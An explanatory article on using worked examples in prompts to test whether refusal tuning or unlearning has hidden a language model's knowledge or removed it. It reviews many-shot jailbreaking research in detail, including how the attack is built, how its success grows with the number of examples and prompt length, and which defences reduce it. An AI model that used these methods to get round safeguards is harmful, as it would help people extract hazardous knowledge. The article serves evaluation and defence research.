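# Few-shot and many-shot prompting as a test for suppressed knowledge in language models

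## Suppressed and absent knowledge, and what examples in the prompt can test

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from the text they are trained on. Developers would rather a model not share some of this knowledge, such as hazardous biology, private details about people, copyrighted books and politically sensitive history, so they often train it further to stop it answering questions on a chosen subject. The model then fails questions it used to get right. It may decline to answer, write gibberish, or do no better than chance on multiple-choice questions with four options.

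Knowledge is suppressed if it is still in the model but further training has made the model unlikely to express it. It is absent if the model never learned it or if further training removed it. Either can cause a bad score, so the score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

One easy way to tell suppressed knowledge from absent knowledge is to put worked examples before the question and see whether correct answers return. Each example, usually a question with its answer, is called a demonstration or "shot". A demonstration test compares a model's answers with and without demonstrations. Few-shot prompts contain a handful of demonstrations, and many-shot prompts contain dozens to hundreds. According to *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), low accuracy on straightforward questions does not necessarily mean that a model has forgotten anything. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models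 Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered facts that models had supposedly lost.

### How a prompt changes an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that knowledge is spread across many weights and entangled with other knowledge, which makes it hard to remove or inspect.

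Most tests look at behaviour, which depends on the prompt as well as the weights. A plain test question measures *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the right answer *y* given the question *x*. If that is close to zero, this prompt does not bring the answer out. But that result does not determine *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*), the probability of the right answer when some other text *c* comes before the question.

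In a demonstration test, *c* is a set of demonstrations. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied such prompts systematically in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They used the term in-context learning for the process in which a model receives an instruction, some demonstrations or both, and continues the task "simply by predicting what comes next", without any change to its weights. After a series of questions with answers, the most likely continuation of another question is an answer in the same style. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for roughly 10 to 100 demonstrations. Later models accept far longer prompts.

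Prompting with examples doesn't change the weights, so it tests the model the developer made. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with methods that retrain or edit a model to see what knowledge returns. Those methods in effect produce a new model, which may have learned the knowledge during retraining or editing.

The role of demonstrations is less settled. Brown and colleagues could not say whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or identified tasks it had met in training. They suspected that the answer varied by task, since translation had to come from training but the use of made-up words might be learned from the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) defines the two possibilities separately. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a task it already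 knows, and its prediction would be the same if it saw the inputs and answers as separate, unpaired lists. For example, it can recognize a sentiment task from film reviews marked "positive" or "negative" even when some of the marks are wrong. In task learning, the model acquires a new rule linking inputs to answers, so it needs the correct pairing. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traces the two to largely different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The boundary between them is not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model that seems to learn a new rule may be matching the pattern to a concept from its training, which would make the learning an advanced form of recognition.

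### Refusing and forgetting

Developers have two main ways of stopping a model from answering on a subject, and they aim at different things.

Refusal tuning targets how a model responds by training it to refuse unwanted requests. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) built such a model for comparison in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. For each question on a hazardous topic, they marked a stock refusal as the preferred response and the correct answer as the rejected one. Training on these pairs makes the refusal more likely and the answer less likely, but it doesn't require the model to lose the knowledge behind the answer. *Deep Ignorance*, a post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, says today's widely known safeguards rely mainly on this kind of suppression, together with filters on what users type.

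Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model. The material to be removed is called the forget set. Łucki and colleagues describe the ideal result as a model that nobody could distinguish from one retrained from scratch without that material. If *A*(*D*) is the model trained on data *D*, and *F* is the forget set, unlearning should turn *A*(*D*) into something equivalent to *A*(*D* without *F*). Retraining a large model for every deletion takes far too much compute, so practical methods approximate the result. Some run ordinary training in reverse on the forget set while continuing normal training on other text to preserve the model's other knowledge. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the forbidden subject comes up.

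If approximate unlearning trains a model to produce noise when asked about viruses, the model can meet that objective while its knowledge of viruses remains in the weights. Łucki and colleagues ask whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or merely "obfuscates" it, much as refusal tuning does. Shankar and colleagues add attenuation as a middle case between behavioural suppression and true forgetting. In attenuation, training has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it, and partial recovery may still be possible. None of the unlearning methods they review achieves true forgetting in the strict sense.

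The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is never to train the model on it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI and its collaborators filtered biology-related text out of the training data "to deny the model this knowledge entirely", as the University of Oxford (2025) put it. Testers can give the same prompts to a model known to lack the knowledge and to one that may be suppressing it, then compare the responses.

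### The demonstration test, step by step

In outline the procedure is simple.

1. Choose questions with known answers on the subject in dispute. Four-option questions are common because guessing gives a known score, the chance level of 25%.
2. Put them to the original model, as it was before the refusal tuning or unlearning. Facts that it never knew cannot come back.
3. Put the same questions to the treated model with no demonstrations. This is the baseline.
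4. Put them to the treated model again with demonstrations in front and everything else unchanged.
5. Give the original model the same demonstrations too, since they might help any model.

The fifth step is easy to skip. Suppose the treated model's score rises from 26% to 45% with demonstrations, while the original's rises from 68% to 70%. The demonstrations helped the treated model much more, plausibly by lifting a suppression. If both scores had risen by twenty points, it would be more likely that the plain questions were badly posed. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* by giving an unlearned model and its original the same background text. A control model known to lack the knowledge is a further safeguard, because any rise in its score must come from the prompt.

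Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the demonstrations. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) used five answered questions from a school, college or professional subject, sometimes one as remote from biology as law, before asking about the subject the model was supposed to have forgotten. *RepSelect* (2026) is stricter and draws demonstrations at random from related material that overlaps with neither the unlearning text nor the test questions. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) deliberately varied how close the demonstrations were to the hazardous test questions, using general biology questions, safe questions close to the hazardous ones, and other questions from the hazardous test itself.

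Demonstrations closely related to the tested facts may recover more suppressed knowledge, but they also give the model more information. Disjoint demonstrations contain none of the tested facts and don't help the model infer them. Similarly, Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning for safety to have failed if there is even one way to recover substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by changing them only with data that has little or nothing to do with the target knowledge.

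### When the score rises

A tester usually hopes to show recall, meaning that the model answered from knowledge stored in its weights and the demonstrations only made it more likely to use that knowledge. This resembles what Pan and colleagues call task recognition. The prompt identifies the task as a quiz that calls for answers, and the answers come from training.

The main alternative to suppressed knowledge is that the model learned the answer from the prompt, either from the demonstrations or from other added text. This can easily happen by accident. Diamant and colleagues tried having a second language model write text to go before each question, but dropped the method because the text kept leaking information about the answers. In one case, it stated the fact that the question asked for. They could screen out explicit leaks like this, but vaguer hints that made the model more likely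 to choose the right option were harder to catch.

The risk that examples in the prompt teach a model the tested knowledge, rather than bring out what it already had, depends on what the test covers. Five questions about chemistry do not reveal the name of a character in a novel, because no rule leads from one to the other. A skill such as decoding a cipher does follow a rule, and enough solved cases may teach the skill to a model that never had it. Examples that don't teach what is being tested are therefore much easier to arrange for isolated facts than for skills.

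Third, the model may have had trouble with the format. Brown and colleagues remark that a question without examples can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form the answer should take. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, checked for this by scoring each question twice. The first score uses the model's written answer, which must be a bare A, B, C or D to be valid. The second uses whichever of the four letters the model gives the highest probability. If the second score was already high without demonstrations, the model already had the knowledge and the demonstrations only taught it the answer format.

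Demonstrations can also weaken a refusal. A prompt full of answered questions makes another answer a more likely continuation than "I can't help with that", and many-shot jailbreaking exploits this effect with large numbers of demonstrations. A model that answers more questions doesn't necessarily know more, and Doshi and Stickland report accuracy both over all questions and over only those the model answered. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 four-option questions and gets 12 right. With demonstrations, it answers all 100 and gets 27 right. Its overall accuracy rises from 12% to 27%, but its accuracy on answered questions falls from 60% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Only correct answers beyond the chance level count as recovered knowledge. If the model stops refusing and its new answers are right, the demonstrations have both weakened the refusal and helped it recall the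 answers, as one would expect if refusal tuning had suppressed the knowledge.

### When it does not

A score that stays flat as demonstrations are added is consistent with absent knowledge, but also with suppression that a few demonstrations are too weak to lift. Diamant and colleagues found that demonstrations left most of their unlearned models near chance, but that a more aggressive method, an automated search for effective prompts with access to the weights, raised several of the same models well above chance. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, found that sensitive information was recoverable from models' hidden representations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, in cases where the usual output tests indicated successful unlearning.

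Demonstrations may also fail to raise a model's score on hazardous questions because unlearning damaged its ability to use a prompt at all. Researchers can check for this by putting demonstrations before harmless questions that the original model answers easily. In Diamant and colleagues' experiments, several unlearned models scored above chance on such questions without demonstrations but only at chance with them. For a model in that state, a flat score on the hazardous questions is almost no evidence about what the weights contain.

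A single rise in accuracy to well above chance, using demonstrations that don't overlap with the test questions, is therefore enough to refute a claim that the knowledge is gone. If accuracy doesn't rise, that shows only that the prompts tried didn't elicit the knowledge, and other prompts still might.

### Judging a claim of removal

Whether suppression is adequate depends on who might try to recover the knowledge and how the developer releases the model. Shankar and colleagues consider it adequate for keeping a model from reciting copyrighted text under ordinary use, but not for hazardous knowledge, which they think the model must truly forget. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for attempts to get round a refusal, but it can't do this once it publishes the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026)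 notes that further training can often cheaply undo protections added after the main training. Filtering the data beforehand tends to be harder to reverse, and the institute reports that some developers have cited it to justify releasing weights openly.

Regulators and customers often have to take such statements on trust. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model described filtering out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, but a researcher it interviewed complained that AI companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell what they do. Shankar and colleagues argue that the field cannot currently certify that unlearning in any deployed product has removed knowledge rather than concealed it. They liken today's evaluations to a security inspection that checks whether a lock is engaged but never tries to pick it.

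A demonstration test is a modest attempt to get past suppression, and an outsider can run one with only the ability to send prompts. However, the outsider usually lacks the original model, which the developer may never have released, and so cannot carry out the second and fifth steps of the procedure. A developer who says only that a model declines certain questions has made a claim about its behavior, and any compliant answer that demonstrations produce counts against that claim. The claim that a capability has been removed is stronger, and testing it properly may require the developer to provide the earlier version for comparison.

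## Many-shot jailbreaking and the number of examples

Demonstrations are easiest to study on models trained to refuse, because nobody doubts that such a model still has the knowledge. It is less clear how many demonstrations it takes to get an answer. The main evidence comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak made almost entirely of demonstrations. The prompt is a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with prohibited requests, followed by the real request. Other researchers had already tried this with a handful of examples. Using hundreds became practical during 2023, when the longest prompts models could accept grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million.

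### The original experiments

Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, a model from Anthropic, where the study originated. They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. They used three sets of questions. The first asked for help with harmful activities such as deception or making weapons. The second contained yes/no questions from a personality test for traits like psychopathy. The third contained harmless questions, and the unwanted behaviour was insulting the user. Only the first set could reveal suppressed knowledge. The results on the other two concern only behaviour, because a model needs no special knowledge to answer "yes" or insult someone.

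The attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with five demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. On the harmful requests, the share of harmful responses was still rising when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models to adopt the unwanted behaviour.

Anil and colleagues measured success in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of prohibited requests that the model answers, as judged by a classifier that detects refusals. The negative log-likelihood is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives a particular prohibited answer chosen in advance. It is 0 when the answer is certain, about 0.7 at a probability of one half and about 4.6 at 1%, so lower values mean the model is more likely to give the answer. They averaged it over many questions and many random selections of demonstrations.

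Negative log-likelihood picks up changes that attack success rate misses. If demonstrations raise the probability of a prohibited answer from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would probably still refuse every time in a test of 50 questions. Its attack success rate would then stay at zero, but the answer's negative log-likelihood would fall from 13.8 to 6.9.

Negative log-likelihoods depend heavily on the length and exact wording of the chosen answer. In several of the insult experiments they were above 100, so the probability of the chosen insult was below one in 10^43. Yet with enough demonstrations, the model insulted users almost every time, using different words. Negative log-likelihoods are therefore useful for comparing different numbers of demonstrations on the same set of answers, but not for comparing different sets of answers.

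### The power law

Once there were enough demonstrations, the averages followed a simple curve:

negative log-likelihood = *C n*^(−*α*) + *K*

Here *n* is the number of demonstrations. *C* sets the curve's starting height, which is *C* + *K* at one demonstration. The exponent *α* sets how fast the curve falls, so each doubling of *n* multiplies the part above *K* by 2^(−*α*). *K* is a floor that the curve approaches. If *K* is zero and both axes are logarithmic, the curve becomes a straight line, where *C* sets the intercept (how high the line sits) and *α* sets the slope. Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how likely the model is to comply with no demonstrations, although the formula is undefined at *n* = 0.

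In a hypothetical model with *C* = 8, *α* = 0.5 and *K* = 0, the negative log-likelihood is 8 with one demonstration, 4 with four, 2 with 16 and 1 with 64, so it halves each time the number of demonstrations quadruples. The table shows the corresponding probabilities of the prohibited answer and adds two variants of the model, one with a higher intercept and one with a lower exponent.

| Demonstrations | Original (*C* = 8, *α* = 0.5) | Higher intercept (*C* = 16, *α* = 0.5) | Lower exponent (*C* = 8, *α* = 0.1) |
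|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 2% |

A positive *K* would cap the probability. With *K* = 3, no number of demonstrations could raise it above e^(−3), or about 5%.

Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six harmless question sets, including trivia, logic and common sense. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works by the same mechanism as other in-context learning. The result also means that a falling curve is not in itself a sign of suppression. A model that nobody has trained to hide anything becomes more likely to answer a trivia question correctly as the prompt includes more trivia questions, even though those other questions rarely contain the answer. A tester who wants to use the curve therefore needs the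 original model's curve for comparison.

When the real question was about deception, demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category failed, but demonstrations drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as ones that matched the question. This suggests that the examples in a test for suppressed knowledge don't have to touch the tested subject as long as they are varied. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to have larger exponents and so needed fewer demonstrations.

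### What safety training changed

Anil and colleagues then tracked how the curve changed as they trained models further. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for good responses and penalized for bad ones. Both raised the intercept, so the model became less likely to comply when shown few or no demonstrations. Neither lowered the exponent, so each additional demonstration still helped as much as before.

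Training models specifically against the attack also raised the intercept but barely changed the exponent. The team used supervised fine-tuning to teach models to respond properly to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, then tested them on prompts with up to 30.

Some algebra shows why this matters. Suppose the model usually complies once its negative log-likelihood has fallen to some level *L*. With *K* at zero, the number of demonstrations needed is

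*n* = (*C* / *L*)^(1/*α*)

Doubling *C* multiplies the required number of demonstrations by 2^(1/*α*). For the invented model that is a factor of four, which raises the requirement from 256 demonstrations to 1,024. The attacker then needs a longer prompt, but the attack still succeeds if the model accepts one. Cutting *α* from 0.5 to 0.1 instead raises the requirement from 256 to about a trillion, more than any model could read. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher intercept might be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but they also found that combining the attack with another jailbreak could lower the intercept again.

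A test for suppressed knowledge may need far more than a few demonstrations. Claude 2.0 showed no compliance with five demonstrations but complied with 256, so a tester who stopped at five would have recorded a negative result.

### A flatter slope on Llama 3.1 8B

A later study, *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), did change the slope. It used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights Meta has published, and found the power law again. The replication was not fully independent, because Panickssery had also co-written the original paper. On the insult questions, two other language models acting as judges rated 98% of Llama's responses appropriate with no demonstrations, 58% with four, and only 3% or 4% with 48. The demonstrations had less effect on three sets of harmful requests, where 54% to 79% of responses were still appropriate at the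 longest prompts tested.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended in a proper response, and the rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities. On the insult questions, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is nearly flat. At the longest prompts, the judges rated 96% to 100% of responses appropriate across all four sets.

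Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where the earlier team failed because they varied how their training attacks labelled the speakers. They report that without this variety, the model did not generalize beyond its training set. A simpler difference between the studies is that the earlier team trained on at most ten demonstrations, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on between 8 and 65.

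It is uncertain how far the protection extends. The tests stopped at 48 demonstrations because the researchers took the model's limit to be 8,192 tokens. On one set of harmful requests, the slope had become shallower without reaching zero, and they estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on those requests at around 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, about four times the limit they assumed. They acknowledge that attacks longer than they could test might start to work better. Other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on prompts of 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack is quite possible.

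The fine-tuned model could still learn from harmless examples. It did as well as before on a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the rule from its prompt. One safeguard for a demonstration test is to check that demonstrations still help with harmless questions. A model trained this way would pass that check but respond little or not at all to demonstrations on the prohibited subject. The tester could easily conclude that the model lacked the knowledge when it had only learned to resist this kind of prompt.

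### Number of examples or length of prompt

In the studies so far, adding demonstrations also made the prompt longer, so either change could have caused the effect. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two by building three sets of harmful demonstrations that each filled 128,000 tokens. The sets contained 128, 512 and 2,048 examples, with shorter examples in the larger sets. They tested several Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, chosen because models refused them when asked plainly.

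The attack success rate followed the length of the prompt, and the number of examples affected only the point at which success began to decline. If the number of examples had determined success, the collection of short examples should have worked at much shorter prompt lengths than the others, but it did not.

That decline departs from the power law. Most of these experiments included an instruction designed to undermine the model's refusals. With that instruction, attack success first peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the 128,000-token limit. With a harmless instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared that limit.

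Kim and colleagues went on to replace the harmful demonstrations with other material of the same length:

- Harmless questions and answers did about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they did better.
- Ordinary prose, with no questions or answers in it, was more effective than question-and-answer examples on the Llama 3.1 models and the largest Qwen model.
- Meaningless placeholder text matched or beat the harmful demonstrations on the Llama models.
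- A single example repeated 512 times beat 512 different ones on the Llama models, even when the example was harmless.

These results show that the content of the examples contributed much less than the original account would suggest. They do not show that filler alone is enough to defeat a model's refusals, because the prompts also contained the malicious instruction. Varying the topics did not consistently help, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because they used examples from public datasets, while the earlier team generated new ones.

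It is unclear why the two studies differ so much. Kim and colleagues measured attack success rates, whereas the power law describes negative log-likelihoods, and a model can become steadily more likely to give one particular answer without its success rate rising just as steadily. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the success rates for Claude 2.0 also rose without a dip. Differences between the models may also contribute. According to Kim and colleagues, Meta had reported using fine-tuning to strengthen Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. They also tested the version of Llama 3.1 8B from before it was trained to follow instructions. Harmful demonstrations made that version more compliant and harmless ones did not, which is closer to what one would expect, but the pattern reversed after the training.

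A demonstration test therefore needs one more control, a prompt filled to the same length with irrelevant text. If this filler restores correct answers as well as the demonstrations do, then something other than the examples prompted the model to use its knowledge. We could still conclude that the model has the knowledge, and the evidence might even be stronger, because irrelevant text can't have taught it the subject.

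### Drift away from refusal

While the studies above look at a model's output, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also examined its internal activity in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before the same prohibited question and recorded the activity at the final token. To compare the recordings, they plotted them on a two-dimensional map where ordinary harmful and harmless prompts fall in different regions.

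With one demonstration, the question lay among the harmful prompts on the map, and the model refused it. As demonstrations were added, it moved gradually toward the harmless prompts, and at 16 it lay among them. The wording of the question stayed the same, but the model came to process it more like a harmless one. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both showed this drift, which fits the idea that refusal training leaves knowledge in place and attaches a refusal to anything the model classifies as harmful.

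Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. They argue that *N* harmful examples in the prompt shift the model's internal activity in the same direction as training on those examples would, without changing the weights. Their derivation is less conclusive than they make it sound, and the measured drift is better evidence. The central equation assumes that the prompt acts like a small training step and then works out the consequences. It also divides the total effect by *N*, so as written it gives the average effect per example, which need not grow as examples are added.

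The account led to a simple defence called SafeEnd, which adds one fixed demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's question. On a standard set of harmful requests, SafeEnd cut the success rate of many-shot attacks from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o. The models still answered ordinary questions, and their scores on general benchmarks fell by less than one point.

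The refusal's position made most of the difference. On Llama, the attack success rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt and 42.5% with the same refusal in the middle. Anil and colleagues had seen something similar on Claude 2.0 with an attack of 205 demonstrations. Placing refusals before the attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while placing written warnings both before and after it lowered the rate to 2%.

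Without the defence, success generally rose as Chen and colleagues went from 32 to 256 demonstrations, but not on every model. Qwen climbed steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 reached only 10.7% and 12.1% at 256. Llama peaked at 64. The paper is inconsistent about two of the figures, giving 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen as results at 32 demonstrations in one place and as the highest points of these curves in another. Tests on censored Chinese models also found a peak, at 16 examples. A tester therefore has to try a range of example counts, because the longest prompt may not be the most revealing.

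SafeEnd also makes a negative result harder for outsiders to interpret. It needs no access to the weights, so a company could add the extra demonstration to every prompt on its own servers without telling anyone. A many-shot test would then measure the whole service, not just the model, and a low score would be even weaker evidence of what the model knows.

### Willing answers and correct answers

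A more basic problem with using attack success rates as evidence of knowledge is that they don't measure whether responses are correct. The classifiers and judges in these studies assess only whether a response is a refusal or whether it is harmful, so a confident but useless recipe could count as a success.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness directly. It is difficult to grade real answers to dangerous questions, so they made models refuse subjects with known answers, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice biology. They did this by instructing the models to refuse, by fine-tuning them to refuse, or by rewording sums so that they sounded sinister. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and compared the model's accuracy on the questions it answered with the original model's accuracy. The "jailbreak tax" is the fraction lost:

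tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost, so a drop from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. It varied enormously between methods that were about equally good at getting answers. Attacks in which a second language model rewrote the prompt reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92% of its original value. Many-shot prompts, with 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, largely preserved accuracy.

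When Nikolić and colleagues instructed Llama 3.1 70B to refuse biology questions, many-shot prompts got it to answer fewer than 20% of them. The original model scored 79.2% on the same test, so it had the knowledge. If the instructed model was about as accurate on the questions it did answer, it got at most 16% of the whole test right, which is below chance. The knowledge is therefore visible only in its accuracy on the questions it answered, and with so few answers, there is some risk that these were mainly the easier ones.

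Many-shot prompting can also overcome a refusal without getting the right answer, even when the model is able to give it. In one case, after 100 demonstrations, a model attempted a word problem about smuggling that it had previously refused. It explained its working in detail but arrived at 7 kilograms, when the correct answer was 20. The prompt succeeded as an attack but failed as a test of whether the model could do the sum, since the model had solved the same problem when the wording was harmless.

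Newer models seem to lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on biology and other science questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between small and large versions of Llama 3.1. The jailbreaks impaired recall less than reasoning. Across all the Claude models, the average loss was 12.0% on a biology test that needs almost no reasoning and 21.8% on one that needs a great deal.

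Only one of the 28 jailbreaks used many demonstrations, and 19 involved ciphers that the model had to decode, so these averages are weak evidence about many-shot prompts. The questions were also harmless, and the models would have answered them without a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured how much a jailbreak damages a model's answers, whether or not it would have overcome a refusal, rather than its attack success rate.

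## The return of a suppressed task in small models

The power law describes how compliance grows with the number of demonstrations, but none of its parameters measures how well the model knows the subject. If safety training raises the intercept, it may have damaged the knowledge or only made it harder to reach. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a law with a separate term for each possibility. They then trained small models from scratch on artificial data, suppressed part of what the models had learned, and tried to bring it back with demonstrations. They knew what there was to recover because they had generated the data.

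### Deriving the law

The derivation treats in-context learning as working out what kind of text the prompt is. This idea goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). If training text comes from many sources, the best way to predict the next token is to weight each source by how well it accounts for the text so far. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model trained to predict such text will approximate this weighting without explicitly running Bayes' rule.

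The simplest case has two tasks. The demonstrations illustrate one of them, the target. The other is a rival, such as refusing. Before any demonstrations, the model gives the target a prior probability *ρ* and the rival 1 − *ρ*.

Suppose each demonstrated answer has likelihood *P* under the target task, as the model has learned it, and likelihood *Q* under the rival task. If the model knows the target task well, *P* is high.

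Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence. If the demonstrations are independent, *n* of them have probability *P*^*n* under the target and *Q*^*n* under the rival. The odds in favour of the target are then

odds after *n* demonstrations = [*ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)] × (*P* / *Q*)^*n*

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the posterior, which is the target's updated probability. The expected probability of the next correct answer is an average of *P* and *Q*, weighted by the posteriors of the two tasks:

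expected probability = [*ρ P*^(*n*+1) + (1 − *ρ*) *Q*^(*n*+1)] / [*ρ P*^*n* + (1 − *ρ*) *Q*^*n*]

With more than two tasks, the top and bottom each get one term per task.

The formula counts every demonstration as one full update. Real models read token by token, and some demonstrations are more informative than others, so Arora and colleagues replace *n* with *Kn*, where *K* is an efficiency coefficient estimated from the data. At *K* = 0.5, two demonstrations do the work of one. (This *K* is unrelated to the floor in the power law, which has the same letter.) Setting the odds to one gives the number of demonstrations at which the two tasks are equally likely:

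*n* = ln[(1 − *ρ*) / *ρ*] / [*K* ln(*P* / *Q*)]

The proof assumes that the demonstrations are identical, which they never are in practice. When they vary, some prompts would reach even odds with fewer demonstrations than others, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually than the formula predicts.

### Suppressed and eroded tasks

Suppose *K* is 1, the target task gives each of its own examples probability 0.8, and the rival gives each of them 0.2. Training has cut the target's prior to 0.001. The target's odds against the rival start at 1 to 999, and each demonstration multiplies them by 0.8/0.2, or 4. After five demonstrations they are 1,024 to 999, or almost even. The expected probability of a correct answer is 0.20 with no demonstrations, 0.50 with five and 0.80 with ten.

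The table compares this case with two others. In the second, training has pushed the prior down to one in a million. In the third, the prior is 0.001 again, but training has also weakened the model's knowledge of the task, so *P* has dropped from 0.8 to 0.3.

| Demonstrations | Prior 0.001, *P* = 0.8 | Prior 0.000001, *P* = 0.8 | Prior 0.001, *P* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
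| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Making the prior a thousand times smaller raises the number of demonstrations needed for even odds only from about five to about ten, because that number depends on the logarithm of the prior. With erosion, each demonstration multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so reaching even odds takes about 17 demonstrations, and the curve levels off at 0.3.

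All three models start at 0.20, so a test without demonstrations can't distinguish them. A test with five demonstrations still can't distinguish the deeply suppressed task from the eroded one. The plateau can distinguish these two because it depends on *P* and not on the prior. The plateau, compared with the original model's, is therefore a better measure of how much knowledge a model has retained than the curve's starting point.

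The law can also represent something like absent knowledge, as a prior of exactly zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. For any prior above zero, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves, under mild conditions, that an ideal Bayesian predictor converges on the true task as examples accumulate. But severe erosion can look the same as a zero prior. If *P* fell below the rival's 0.2, each demonstration would count against the target, and the curve would stay near 0.20 indefinitely.

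A plateau can overstate or understate what a model knows. The law assumes that the model only chooses among tasks it already has, but real models can also learn new rules from a prompt, which could raise the plateau above what their stored knowledge alone would produce. A low plateau can result from lost knowledge, but also from training a model to resist such prompts, as Ackerman and Panickssery did.

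### Artificial data from five sources

Arora and colleagues used GINC, a synthetic dataset introduced in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, so that they would know the right answers. Its text comes from hidden Markov models, which move at random between internal states, with fixed probabilities for each move, and emit a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. Arora and colleagues used five hidden Markov models and a vocabulary of 50 symbols. Each document came from one of the five, chosen with equal probability, so the correct prior for each was 0.2.

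They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture, ranging from 1 layer and 8 million parameters to 16 layers and 114 million parameters. In the main experiments, every model used the same amount of compute, so smaller models made more passes through the data. In a second set of experiments, every model trained for the same number of steps, which left the smaller ones undertrained.

Each demonstration in these experiments is a run of 3 to 10 symbols. The prompt strings together many runs from the same generator, and the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct last symbol of each run. More demonstrations improved the scores of models with three or more layers, but not of those with one or two.

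In a first check, the fitted law roughly matched the known facts. The estimated priors were noisy but close to equal. *K* tended to rise with the length of the runs, as it should if longer examples carry more information.

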